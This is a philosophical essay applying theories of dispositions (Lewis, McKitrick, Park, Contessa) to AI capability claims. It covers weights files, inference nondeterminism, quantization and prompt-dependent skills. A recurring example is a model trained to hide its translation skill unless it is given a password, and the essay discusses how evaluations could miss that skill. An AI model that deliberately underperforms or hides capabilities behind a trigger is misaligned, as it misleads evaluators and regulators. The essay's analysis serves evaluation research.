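Suppose a model fails at a task, then succeeds after an intervention such as a prompt, more training or extra software. Lewis's analysis suggests asking whether the basis for the success was there before the intervention. If a model instead succeeds at first and fails after an intervention, the question is whether the basis is still there.

Suppose that the developers of model B, which has never seen the language, fine-tune it on the language until it translates on a plain request. Its success shows that the basis is there now, but not that it was there before the fine-tuning. Similarly, a current doesn't show that the wire was live before the electro-fink acted. The comparison is not exact, because the fine-tuning comes before the request and isn't triggered by it. But an evaluator who treats fine-tuning as part of the test faces the same problem.

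B may have had part of the basis all along. Since it can translate with a grammar book, something in its weights must already help it use what it reads about a language. Like the thin walls of the tough glass, this property would help cause the later translations, but the weights would need to contain something more for B to translate on a plain request.

Lewis also described a glass that is fragile because of one property, but a blow would replace that property with a different one that also makes it fragile. The glass would break, but not because of the fragility it had beforehand. Similarly, a model that can already do a task might do it in a new way after training, so success both before and after would not show that the original basis of its ability had survived.

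Model A's developers taught it to translate and then to hide the skill, so a poor translation without the password does not show that the later training removed the basis for the skill. The principle about duplicates also cannot settle whether A is disposed to translate on a plain request. The sorcerer's glass can be compared with unguarded duplicates, but every exact copy of A's weights contains the results of both rounds of training. In that respect A is more like Handfield's enchanted glass.

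The answers also depend on what x is. Lewis noted that some dispositions come in pairs. A yellow disc is disposed to cause a certain sensation in a viewer, and the viewer is disposed to have that sensation on seeing the disc. One can also ascribe a single disposition to the viewer and disc together. The choice usually makes no difference, but it does if seeing the disc would change the disc or the viewer. Lewis's example, taken from Saul Kripke, is "killer yellow", a shade that would instantly kill anyone who saw it. The viewer's disposition to see yellow is finkish because the sight would destroy it, whereas the disc would stay as it was, so its disposition is not finkish.

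A model and a grammar book can form a pair of this kind. If x is the weights, putting the book in the prompt does not change x, so whatever the weights contribute to the translation was already there. If x is the weights and the prompt, adding the book changes x and may supply part of the basis. But adding A's password also changes this larger x. Lewis's analysis does not explain why the book seems to provide a skill while the password seems only to give access to one the model already has.

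The choice of x also matters for failures. A product might send every request in a certain language to a weaker model, which translates badly. If x is the stronger model's weights, the request never reaches x, and the weights keep their basis for translating. If x is the whole product, the switch to the weaker model is part of x, and on Handfield's view the product is not disposed to translate that language well.

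## McKitrick's argument that some dispositions depend on surroundings

Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, which implies that a thing cannot lose one merely because its surroundings change. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) gave examples of dispositions that things seem to lose in this way, and she published a version of the argument in 2003. Her conclusion, the *Extrinsic Dispositions Thesis*, is that some dispositions are extrinsic even if the laws of nature stay the same. Others, such as fragility, can still be intrinsic. To test a property, she checks it against the four marks of a disposition and then asks whether a thing could gain or lose it without changing in itself.

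### The examples

Sydney Shoemaker gives the example of a key that has the power to open locks of a certain design and the power to open his front door. Someone would have to change the key, perhaps by filing it down, to remove the first power, but could remove the second just by replacing the lock on the door. The power to open the door has the marks of a disposition. Its manifestation is the door's opening, its stimulus is someone's turning the key in the lock, and the door would open if someone did turn the key.

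The idea is much older than this debate. In the doctoral thesis *Dispositions*, Bucknell (2015) quotes a 1666 passage by Robert Boyle about the invention of locks. Boyle wrote that when the inventor made a key to fit the first lock, both pieces of iron gained a new capacity, although nothing physical had been added to either.

McKitrick's best-known example is a city that a foreign country protects against air attack. The sensors and anti-aircraft weapons stand outside the city's borders. If the foreign country withdrew them, the city would become vulnerable, even if nothing inside it changed. Vulnerability has a manifestation (harm) and a stimulus (an attack), and a vulnerable city would suffer harm if someone attacked it.

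Other everyday words seem to work the same way. An astronomer may say that Saturn will be visible tonight for the first time this year, though Saturn itself has not changed. Bill Clinton is recognisable because so many people know his face. If he had become a chicken farmer in Arkansas, he could have looked the same and walked through Little Rock unnoticed. McKitrick also imagines a tablet of Egyptian hieroglyphs that lay untouched in a vault around 1800. Nobody could have deciphered it before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone in 1799, but scholars could have done so not long afterwards, so the tablet became decipherable without itself changing.

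McKitrick acknowledges that the ending "-able" does not prove that a word names a disposition. "Desirable" may mean worthy of desire, and a basketball coach who calls the other team beatable means more than that it would lose if it scored fewer points. She also grants that "decipherable" has no precise counterfactual equivalent, but the same is true of "shy" and "irritable", which philosophers readily accept as naming dispositions.

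### Mentioning other things and depending on them

The description of almost every disposition mentions something outside its bearer. A sleeping pill is disposed to put people to sleep when they swallow it, but it has this disposition even in the bottle. McKitrick warns against confusing the circumstances in which a disposition manifests with the circumstances in which a thing has it. The pill's disposition is relationally specified, but that alone does not make it extrinsic.

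She applies this warning to an argument on her own side. A. D. Smith had imagined astronauts taking a sturdy wooden block to Neptune, where one of them knocks it to the ground and it shatters. Smith concluded that the block had become fragile without changing in itself. McKitrick disagrees. She argues that the block was already disposed on Earth to shatter if dropped on Neptune, and that the word "fragile" stands for different dispositions in the two places.

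An example in McKitrick's 2003 paper shows how the same words can describe either an intrinsic or an extrinsic disposition. Suppose she has a lump of sugar in her pocket, so that water is disposed to dissolve the contents of her pocket. If we read "the contents of my pocket" *rigidly*, it refers to that sugar even when we imagine the pocket holding something else, so the water keeps its disposition if she swaps the sugar for a pebble. If we read it *non-rigidly*, it refers to whatever the pocket holds at the time. The water then loses the disposition when she makes the swap, although nothing has happened to the water.

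Several of the other examples also have two readings.

| Description | Rigid reading | Non-rigid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Opens my front door | Opens the type of lock now on the door | Opens the door with whatever lock it has at the time |
| Makes a scale show 60 kilograms in the local gravity | Does so in the Earth's gravity | Does so in the gravity of wherever the person is |
| The people around him would recognise him | Americans of the 1990s, with the memories they have, would recognise him | Whoever lives around him would recognise him |

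The words "with the memories they have" are needed because a rigid description fixes which people or things it refers to, but they could still change. McKitrick notes that if someone altered the genes of all humans so that cyanide no longer harmed them, cyanide would seem to stop being poisonous to humans without itself changing. To make a disposition intrinsic in this way, the description must also fix the relevant features of the outside things.

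### Three objections and her replies

Some philosophers accept only the rigid reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Molnar held that "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" expresses the intrinsic disposition to open locks of a certain type, if it expresses a property at all. Bucknell similarly argues that the key has one power under two descriptions, just as "Jackie Howe" and "the world's fastest shearer" both refer to one man.

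McKitrick replies that the key has both powers, and that its owner mostly cares about the power to open the door. If a locksmith altered the lock and key together so that they still fitted, the key would lose its power to open the old type of lock, but the owner could still get in. Bucknell's comparison also seems to support McKitrick's view. Howe would still be the same man if someone else sheared faster, but he would no longer be the fastest shearer. He would have lost an extrinsic property, much as a pig can stop being the fattest.

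Bucknell also argues that a description can be true of a thing without there being any property that corresponds to it. McKitrick, however, assumes that if an unambiguous description applies to one thing and not to its duplicate elsewhere, the two differ in some extrinsic property. This assumption is controversial if properties have to help explain what happens, but not if a property is just whatever a true description ascribes to a thing.

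Another objection accepts that visibility depends on the lighting but divides visibility into an intrinsic disposition to be seen by a nearby observer in good light and the fact that the light is good. On this view, only the first part is a disposition. McKitrick thinks this is a good analysis of the word "visible", but she sees no reason why the combination shouldn't also be a disposition, since it has its own manifestation, stimulus and counterfactual. Alexander Bird similarly reduces weight to mass. But a scale's reading also depends on gravity, so an intrinsic disposition that underlies weight does not make weight intrinsic.

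A related objection to the city example is that the shield only masks the city's vulnerability, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. McKitrick accepts that people sometimes talk this way, as when they call newborn babies vulnerable however well their parents protect them. But she thinks most people would say that she is less vulnerable in Central Park at night with bodyguards than a duplicate of her would be without them. She relies on how people use the word, and they evidently use it both ways. Having both uses is enough for her thesis, provided that the one she has in mind also picks out a disposition.

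The remaining objection to McKitrick's argument is that her examples are contrived, not natural properties. A red cape that is "disposed to provoke the nearest animal" when it is close to a bull, but not when it is close to a rabbit, may seem like a trick with words. McKitrick asks what standard of naturalness would admit "disposed to provoke bulls" but exclude "disposed to provoke the nearest animal". She also points out that "vulnerable" and "visible" are ordinary single words.

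The point about single words is weak, because "weed" and "imported" are ordinary words too, and neither stands for a natural property in Lewis's sense. But fragility isn't perfectly natural either, since different structures make an eggshell and a wine glass fragile, and a standard strict enough to exclude vulnerability might well exclude fragility too.

### Park's rejection

In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Seungbae Park rejects all of McKitrick's examples. He argues that the key keeps its disposition to open the door after the owner changes the lock, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. But by this standard, every key is disposed to open every door, since any key would open any door if someone first fitted a matching lock.

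Park similarly argues that the shielded city is still vulnerable because it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the shield. This doesn't follow. A sober person would be drunk after a bottle of whisky, but that doesn't make them drunk now. Park has a stronger argument when he compares the city to a glass and says that its vulnerability comes from its physical structure. The city is still disposed to suffer damage when bombs land on it. But McKitrick's example concerns what would happen if someone *attacked* the city, and the shield affects that.

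Park's definition of a disposition requires two objects to interact and each to change in some way. When an astronomer looks at Saturn, the astronomer changes and Saturn does not, so Park denies that Saturn is disposed to be seen. Applied strictly, the definition would awkwardly imply that a weights file has no disposition to translate, because translating a sentence leaves the file unchanged, although a running model might have one.

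He also argues that extrinsic dispositions explain nothing. Changing the lock does not change the key itself, so in his view the key's power to open the door cannot help explain why the door opens, and by Ockham's razor we should not believe in things that explain nothing. The strength of this objection depends on what a disposition is. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, distinguish dispositions, which an object has simply if it is disposed in a certain way, from powers, which philosophers posit to explain why objects are so disposed. Ockham's razor is a good reason not to posit extrinsic powers, but it has much less force against extrinsic dispositions in this sense, because anyone who accepts that the key would open the door already accepts all that such a disposition requires.

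Park's last argument is that McKitrick's definition wrongly implies that a glass alone in the universe would not be fragile, since such a universe contains no blows or breakages. But McKitrick requires only a *type* of event that would count as the manifestation and a type of circumstance that would bring it about. No event of either type has to occur.

### Contessa's two theses

Gabriele Contessa argues, in a paper announced on his blog under the heading *Draft*, that all causal bases might still be intrinsic even if some dispositions are extrinsic. For example, a key's shape helps it open a door, and that shape stays the same when someone changes the lock.

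A reader of the blog objected that the basis is the match between the key's shape and the pins of the lock on the door, which is extrinsic. Contessa replied that "having a shape that matches the lock" is another way of picking out the shape. Similarly, he argued, if he and the reader both have a mass of 70 kilograms, he does not have an additional property of having the same mass as the reader. The duplication test suggests that he does, because he would lose this property if the reader gained weight, even if he stayed the same. But Contessa takes a sparse view of properties, on which some statements about what things are disposed to do are true without each needing a special dispositional property to make it true.

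McKitrick also pointed out that one can turn any extrinsic disposition into an intrinsic one by moving the outside conditions into the stimulus. The key is disposed to open the door *when someone turns it in the door and the door has the right type of lock*, and it keeps this disposition whatever lock is on the door. One can also attribute the disposition to the key and lock together. Under either change, it is still true that the key could open the door yesterday and cannot open it today.

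Contessa's distinction matters for AI because people can easily confuse the claim that a capability's causal basis is in the weights with the claim that the capability belongs to the weights alone. If researchers find that everything a model contributes to a translation comes from its weights, they have established the first claim but not the second, because the capability they have in mind may also depend on something outside the model.

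### Two readings of a capability claim

A model's capability to *translate when given this exact prompt* is specified relationally, because the prompt is outside the weights. But the prompt is a fixed piece of text, and the model has the disposition even if nobody ever types that text. If the tokenizer and other background conditions are also fixed, the capability may well be intrinsic.

If the developers of model A lose its password and nobody knows another way to make it translate, the claim that A *can be made to translate by methods now known* is false. If someone then finds the password in an old notebook, the claim becomes true without any change to the weights, so A is in a position like that of the tablet in the vault.

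The same can happen to model B, which needs a grammar book. Before linguists wrote the book, there may have been no known way to make B translate. Once they publish it, people become able to get B to translate, just as the Rosetta Stone made the tablet decipherable. Yet in another sense, B was disposed to translate if given that text even before anyone had written it, as the wooden block was disposed to shatter on Neptune before it left Earth.

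A and B are therefore alike under both readings. Each is disposed to translate when given a certain text, and each becomes translatable by known methods when people acquire that text. So the distinction between the readings does not explain why it seems natural to say that A, but not B, had the skill all along.

The distinction affects how long a test result stays true. "None of these forty prompts made the model translate" refers to a fixed list, so later discoveries cannot make it false, whereas "No known method makes the model translate" can become false as soon as someone discovers a method. Adding a date helps only partly. "No method known on 1 March makes it translate" will not become false later, but it would have been false if someone had found the password in February, so it still describes an extrinsic property. Some statutes compare a model with the most advanced models, and the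 result of that comparison can also change while the model stays the same.

### A dispute about facts or about a word

Lewis's Willie, the weakling with a strong and protective brother, is like the shielded city in that what would happen in an attack depends on outside protection. Yet it sounds wrong to say that Willie is disposed to harm his attackers, even though it sounds right to call the city not vulnerable.

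The wording may explain this. "Disposed to harm" implies that Willie would do the harming, but if someone attacked him, his brother would do it. "Vulnerable" concerns harm that would happen to the city itself, whoever prevents it. Calling Willie *dangerous to attack* doesn't imply that he does the harming. That description seems true, and it would become false if his brother moved away. The city is therefore a better test of the principle than Willie, because we can't attribute our judgment about it to confusion about who is acting.

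Lewis and McKitrick can agree on all the underlying facts in these cases, including what Willie and the city are like in themselves, who protects them and what would happen in an attack. McKitrick says that if her opponents accept extrinsic properties with manifestations, stimuli and the right counterfactuals, but refuse to call them dispositions, the dispute is "merely a verbal disagreement". One philosopher suggested to her that the word "disposition" favours the other side, because it comes from the Latin for placing and so refers to how a thing's parts are arranged. She answered that "terrific" and "terrible" also share a root, though they differ in meaning.

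The choice of word still affects other arguments. Lewis used the principle that duplicates are disposed alike as a premise against the simple conditional analysis, which he could not do if "disposition" also covered vulnerability. McKitrick gives an example from the philosophy of mind. Someone who fears water is disposed to panic when she believes she is near a lake. Many philosophers think that what a person believes depends partly on her surroundings, including whether the stuff she has encountered is really water. If so, some mental properties are extrinsic. If some of those extrinsic properties are dispositions, then not all dispositions are intrinsic, and McKitrick accepts that conclusion.

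The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many philosophers who accept that claim, but it sides with McKitrick, saying that her examples are hard to dismiss as spurious. She has kept to her view. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's announcement of her later book, *Dispositional Pluralism*, says that some dispositions are intrinsic and others extrinsic, and that they are all dispositions because of their connection to a certain kind of counterfactual fact.

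By contrast, if capabilities are intrinsic dispositions, as Voudouris and colleagues hold, then being translatable by methods now known is not a capability of a model. Yet a regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release may want to know whether it is translatable by those methods.

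## Whether exact copies of the weights must share every capability

Anyone who copies a weights file gets every number that training produced. Whether they also get every capability of the original depends partly on what "the weights" refers to. The term could mean the file stored on a drive, the mathematical function that the weights and architecture determine, or the network as it runs on a particular machine. The duplication test has different results for these three bearers.

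### The stored file

Suppose the drive that holds model B's weights were the only thing in the universe. It would do nothing, because there would be no computer to load the file. But the drive would still have a disposition, as a sleeping pill does in its bottle. If a computer loaded the file with a certain program and ran the model on a passage and a grammar book, it would produce a translation. Every exact copy of the drive would have this disposition too.

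The description has to specify the program, because the same bits can stand for different numbers. Two common formats, BF16 and FP16, both use sixteen bits per number but split them differently between the number's scale and its digits. The bits 0011111110000000 stand for 1 in BF16 and 1.875 in FP16. A program that read B's file in the wrong format would build a different network, almost certainly a useless one. Files usually carry a format label, but a program has to interpret the label too. So the numbers depend on how a program reads the bits, even though the pattern of bits is intrinsic to the drive.

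Specifying just any program is not enough, because a program can supply what the file lacks. Suppose a file of random bits is as long as model A's weights file, and a program has a built-in list of every position where the two files differ. The program could use the list to turn the random bits into A's weights and then run them. The random file is therefore disposed to produce translations when that program reads it, but it would be absurd to credit the file with the skill. The list looks just as random on its own, and the skill doesn't belong to it either, because only the file and the list together determine A's weights.

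Ordinary loading software, by contrast, contains nothing about any particular language, and the same program runs many models that share an architecture. If two weight files are run with the same program, prompt and settings, and only one produces good translations, the difference must come from the files.

Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, deny that software literally has capabilities. They work within Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme for classifying things so that different fields can combine their data. In this scheme, a thing can gain or lose a disposition only by changing physically. Code is a copyable pattern with no material parts, so it cannot have a capability, though the hardware that runs it can. On this view, claims about what an algorithm can do are shorthand for claims about hardware and software together.

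This rules out the file, understood as a pattern that many drives can share, but not an individual drive, which is a material object. The drive would lose its disposition to yield translations under a specified program only if someone altered its bits, so by the scheme's test that disposition seems to belong to the drive.

Beverley and colleagues also define a capability as a disposition whose exercise some organism or group has, or once had, an interest in. Their example is an ancient ritual stick, which keeps its capabilities because a priest once cared about what it could do. If an exact duplicate had formed by chance and nobody had ever cared about it, it would have the same dispositions but no capabilities. On this definition, exact copies can differ in capabilities even if they would behave identically in every test. A safety evaluator has more reason to ask about the disposition than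 about whether it counts as a capability in this sense.

### The mathematical function

Some philosophers of machine learning identify a language model by its parameters and architecture alone, and so by the function it computes. This fits the way people usually talk, since they rarely mention the chips GPT-4 runs on when they describe what it can do. The tokenizer, the sampling method and the prompt then count as background conditions, because evaluators vary them. In general, if every evaluation of a model holds some feature fixed, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model.

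Those who favour this rule regard it as largely a convention. One odd consequence is that if all evaluators settled on the same sampling method, that method would become part of every model, even though no network had changed. Two testers can also apply the rule and reach different answers. A developer can remove a product's hidden instructions but an outside tester cannot, so the outsider may count them as part of the model. Neither consequence does much harm if testers say what they counted as part of the model.

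A function has no location and no causes or effects, so it is awkward to attribute a disposition to it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss which entity, if any, has a mind when a language model runs. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the abstract model because it need not exist anywhere in the world, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies wildly between contexts. Varied behaviour does not prevent something from having capabilities, because one thing can have many dispositions with different stimuli. The other two reasons are problems for Lewis's analysis.

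In that analysis, a stimulus acts on a thing, and a property of the thing helps cause the response. Nothing can act on a function, and a function cannot lose the properties that make it the function it is, so no fink could remove its dispositions. A function also causes nothing. For a function, "it would translate if prompted" can only mean that it assigns certain scores to certain inputs, a mathematical fact that holds whether or not anyone ever builds a computer.

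The duplication test also cannot be applied to the function, because every copy of the file determines the same function and there are no duplicates to compare. One can still ask whether a property of the function would change if the rest of the world did. Its scores would stay the same, but whether anyone owns a computer large enough to calculate them could change.

It may be better to treat the function as a design. Wine glasses made from a drawing would be fragile, even though the drawing is not. Likewise, "this model can translate" could mean that any machine that correctly computed the function, with a given tokenizer and sampling method, would produce translations. Lewis's analysis then applies to the machines. But no real machine computes the function exactly, because computers round numbers, and two machines with the same weights may round differently.

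### The running network

Even "the running network" can refer to more than one thing. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model for some period, from a *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in one conversation on whatever hardware. The two often don't correspond one to one, since a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation over both the abstract model and the hardware.

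For model B, the choice affects which capabilities the bearer has. Suppose the same server handles two users' conversations, and only one user has put the grammar book into theirs. Only the virtual instance in that conversation would translate the next sentence on a plain request. The two instances share their weights but are not duplicates, because a running network also stores intermediate results from the text it has processed. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens and is processing the next, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to that earlier text. An exact copy of a running network would have to match all these stored results as well as the weights.

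To find out what the weights contribute, one can compare servers that have the same weights and software and have not yet received any text. Such servers often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the token with the highest score.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the company's researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.

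The differences come from rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004 and rounds this to 1000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and standard software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. So the answer to one user's prompt can depend on how many other people are using the server. The chip gives the same result every time it repeats the same multiplication on the same data, so it isn't behaving randomly. When Thinking Machines used software that kept the order the same for every batch size, all thousand texts were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead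 of 26 on a separate speed test with a smaller model.

Two exact copies of an ordinary server could therefore give different replies to the same prompt because one was busier. That makes *replying to this prompt with exactly this text* an extrinsic property of the server. One can move the outside condition into the stimulus, as McKitrick did with the key, and say that the server is disposed to give this text when this request arrives together with certain others. That disposition doesn't depend on what other users are actually sending, so in that respect it is intrinsic. Thinking Machines likewise calls the server deterministic if everyone's requests count as its input.

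The number format used in the calculation has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of a small model, TinyLlama, in BF16, then ran the same weights once in BF16 arithmetic and once in the more precise FP32. The two runs produced the same text for only 42% of prompts.

They also give an exact condition for when a change of arithmetic alters the chosen token. Let z(v) be the score of token v under one arithmetic, Δz(v) the amount by which the other arithmetic changes it, and v₁ the token with the highest score at first. Leaving ties aside, the choice changes if and only if, for some other token v,

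Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

A rival overtakes the leader only if it gains more on the leader than the leader's original lead. If the leader scores 5.00 and a rival scores 4.99, and rounding lowers the leader by 0.01 and raises the rival by 0.02, the rival gains 0.03 and overtakes it. If the rival had started at 3.00, the same changes would have left the leader ahead.

Du and colleagues compared TinyLlama in two number formats, BF16 and FP16, and found that switching formats typically changed a token's score by about 0.026. The two formats produced different texts in 59 of 100 cases. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied where the texts diverged, so the median gap between their scores was zero. In matched cases where the texts agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens may differ too.

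### Whether the capability changes as well

Different text does not necessarily mean a different capability. In the Feynman experiment, the texts first diverged over where he was born. Of these, 992 had "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City", both of which are correct. Du and colleagues found the same pattern when Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, wrote computer programs. BF16 and FP16 gave identical text for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% the programs either both passed the tests or both failed.

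Results on mathematics problems were less reassuring. The same model solved 27 of 100 problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved 19 of them in only one format, nine in BF16 and ten in FP16. So the claim that the model can solve a particular problem may be true in one format and false in the other, even though it solves about 27% of such problems in both. Models that are better at the task may be less affected by the format. A Llama model that solved 66% of the problems changed between right and wrong on only 2%, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

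A short test can exaggerate the importance of rounding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, using twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At temperature zero, the scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points with BF16 arithmetic and zero with FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a difference of 9 points is about three problems.

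Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens according to their probabilities and averaged 64 runs for each of six combinations. The standard deviation between combinations then fell to 0.37 points with BF16. It was 0.74 points with FP32, which had removed the variation at temperature zero, so most of the remaining variation was probably due to chance.

On a borderline problem, a tiny disturbance can change whether a model succeeds in a particular run without changing its probability of success. If a capability is a probability of success, as Voudouris and colleagues treat it, copies with identical weights had nearly the same capability on all the hardware in this test. But if a regulator counts a model as capable when it scores above 50% in a single run, whether the model qualifies could depend on the hardware it runs on.

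### Rounded weights

So far the weights have stayed the same while the arithmetic varied. Developers also round the weights themselves to save memory, which is called *quantization*. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at sixteen bits each and 7 gigabytes at eight.

A rounded copy of a model's weights is not a duplicate of the original. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1 in both BF16 and FP16. Many different numbers round to 1, so nobody can recover the original from the rounded file alone. Lewis's principle that duplicates have the same dispositions therefore does not apply to a quantized model and its original. A capability lost in quantization is not a counterexample to the principle, and only a test of the quantized model can show which capabilities it kept.

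Some format changes lose no information. FP32 can represent every BF16 number exactly, so converting a file from BF16 to FP32 changes the bits but keeps the numbers. A drive with the original file and a drive with the converted file are not duplicates, yet they determine the same mathematical function. Being duplicates is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for two drives to hold the same model.

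Coarser rounding is riskier, probably because it changes the scores more and so can overturn larger leads. Du and colleagues recalculated only the network's last step in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. For TinyLlama on mathematics problems, this raised agreement between BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63%. When they rounded the network's main calculations to eight bits throughout, the same recalculation raised agreement by only one percentage point, because the results that reached the last step already differed too much.

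Model A's ability to translate and its tendency to translate badly without the password both depend on its exact weights, and rounding the weights (quantization) might not affect both equally. A quantized copy might translate badly even with the password, or translate well without it. An evaluator who tests a quantized copy before the developer releases the original has tested a different bearer of these dispositions from the one released.

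### Which claims pass the test

Exact copies of a model's weights must share a capability if the claim about that capability specifies everything else that affects the result, because nothing relevant can then differ between them. This includes the program, the arithmetic, the prompt, the sampling method and a working machine. People rarely specify all of this, but how much they need to specify depends on the claim. For example, small differences in rounding can change the exact text a model produces without changing whether it usually translates well, so a claim about the exact text has to specify more.

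The table applies the test to four claims about a model. For the function, "intrinsic" means only that the claim follows from the mathematics.

| Claim | Stored file | Function | Running server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually translates well with a specified program, settings and prompt | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Produces exactly this text at temperature zero | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic if the batch size affects rounding |
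| Scores above 50% in one run of a short test at temperature zero | Extrinsic if the score is near 50% | Intrinsic | Extrinsic if the score is near 50% and the batch size affects rounding |
| Can be made to translate by methods now known | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

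## Capabilities that appear only with the right prompt

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so it cannot give them the basis for a new skill. On Lewis's reformed analysis, it therefore seems that if a model succeeds with some prompt, its weights already had the skill. By this reasoning, both model A, which needs a password, and model B, which needs a grammar book, could translate all along.

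The weights of A and B were always disposed to produce a translation *when given the right text*, but some texts would make almost any model succeed.

### Prompts that carry the answer

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can translate a passage of Chintang, but includes the correct English translation in the prompt. Almost any language model will copy the translation. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and with those weights the model was already disposed to give that output for that prompt before anyone wrote it. If success with some prompt were enough to show a capability, nearly every model could translate every language and prove every theorem that someone had already proved.

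Requiring reliable success on many passages doesn't solve the problem. Evaluators usually build prompts from a template, a rule for turning each test question into an input, and the rule could be to look up the right answer and paste it in. Evaluators could require the added text to be the same for every passage, which would exclude pasted answers unless the text was long enough to list the answers to the whole test. But A's password and B's grammar book are both fixed texts that work for new passages, so this requirement gives no reason to treat the two models differently.

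### The right result by the right process

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a case he credits to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man called the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, styrofoam dishes are disposed to end up broken if struck, but not through the more direct process by which fragile things usually break. Lewis thought calling them fragile would be misleading at best and possibly false.

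Similarly, a model that copies a translation from its prompt produces the right English without translating anything. One could therefore say that a model can translate only if it is disposed to reach the right result by the right process.

Lewis did not think that all dispositions work this way. He gave a simplified account of HIV as an example, in which the virus weakens the defences against other infections, and those infections, rather than the virus itself, kill the person. People still call the virus lethal, so "lethal" requires only the result, whereas "fragile" seems to require a particular process as well.

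Words for capabilities vary in the same way. "Can translate" seems to require a process, while "can give a novice working instructions for a cyberattack" is closer to "lethal", because a safety evaluator has little reason to care whether the model worked out the instructions or memorised them. But a test in which the evaluator pastes the instructions into the prompt doesn't measure the danger, since anyone able to write that prompt would already have the instructions.

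The requirement of a right process excludes pasted answers but not the grammar book, since a person would normally translate a language they had never studied by looking up words and rules. So B with its book seems to use a right process, and so does A with its password. The requirement is also hard to apply, because evaluators see a network's output and usually know little about the process that produced it.

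### The conditional analysis of model abilities

An old idea about human abilities is that someone can do a thing if they would do it if they tried. Some philosophers of machine learning have adapted this idea to models. They first specify a set of test questions, or queries, and what counts as success on each. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is giving their sum. The *conditional analysis of model abilities* then runs as follows:

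*A model M is able to do φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this conditional holds reliably across queries for φ: if the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at doing φ, then M succeeds in doing φ.*

One can call an output directed at φ an attempt, and say that the model is "trying" to do φ, without implying that it has intentions. In the analysis's behavioural test for trying, the output must change after a relevant change to the input, which alters the query, and stay the same after an irrelevant change, which alters only the wording.

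Suppose the query is 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. Changing 23 to 24 is a relevant change, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is an irrelevant one. The table shows the results we would expect from a model that can add, with three different prompts.

| Prompt | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the sum | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Asks for the sum, but says to answer 57 to any question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
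| Asks for the sum, but says to give a random number from 50 to 60 | 57, by luck | Perhaps 52 | Perhaps 55 | No |

All three prompts can produce the correct answer to the original question, but only the first answer is evidence that the model can add. With the second prompt, the output fails to respond to a relevant change. With the third, the output may change when only the wording does. A model that always gave a number one below the correct sum would pass both parts of the test, so it would count as trying to add and failing.

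The analysis can also deal with pasted answers, provided the evaluator changes the prompt in a way that makes copying and adding give different outputs. Suppose the prompt says that the answer is 57 and then asks for 23 + 34. If the evaluator changes the question to 24 + 34 but leaves the pasted answer alone, a model that copies will still give 57, while a model that adds will give 58. If the template also updates the pasted answer to 58, both models will give 58 and the test can't distinguish them.

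The case of B and its grammar book is harder. With the book in its prompt, B's output changes when the passage changes, and the best explanation seems to be that B is translating. B also translates successfully. The definition requires only that this happen under *some* set of background conditions, and a prompt is a background condition, so B is able to translate. The definition gives the same result for A with its password.

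Yet A and B do seem to differ in what they try to do on a plain request. A produces what a weaker model would produce, so it may not be attempting a good translation, and the password changes what it is trying to do. B may already be trying to translate, and the book would then raise its chance of success. This matches the natural verdict that only A had the skill all along. The behavioural test may not detect this difference, though, because A's bad translations could also vary with the passage, as a weak translator's would. There are also few irrelevant changes to test, since almost any change to a passage should change its translation.

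### What changes when a network reads

So far the bearer of the disposition has been the weights, but it could instead be a single run of the network. A prompt does change a run, because the run stores intermediate results from the text it has processed. A run of B that processes the grammar book acquires a disposition to translate the next sentence when simply asked to.

Acquiring a disposition is ordinary. In Lewis's example, glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. A model run that acquires a disposition from its prompt keeps it only while the program keeps the stored results, and a new conversation with the same weights starts without it.

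But a run of A acquires the same disposition by processing the password, so attributing the disposition to the run does not distinguish A from B. Distinguishing them requires knowing what each run got from the text.

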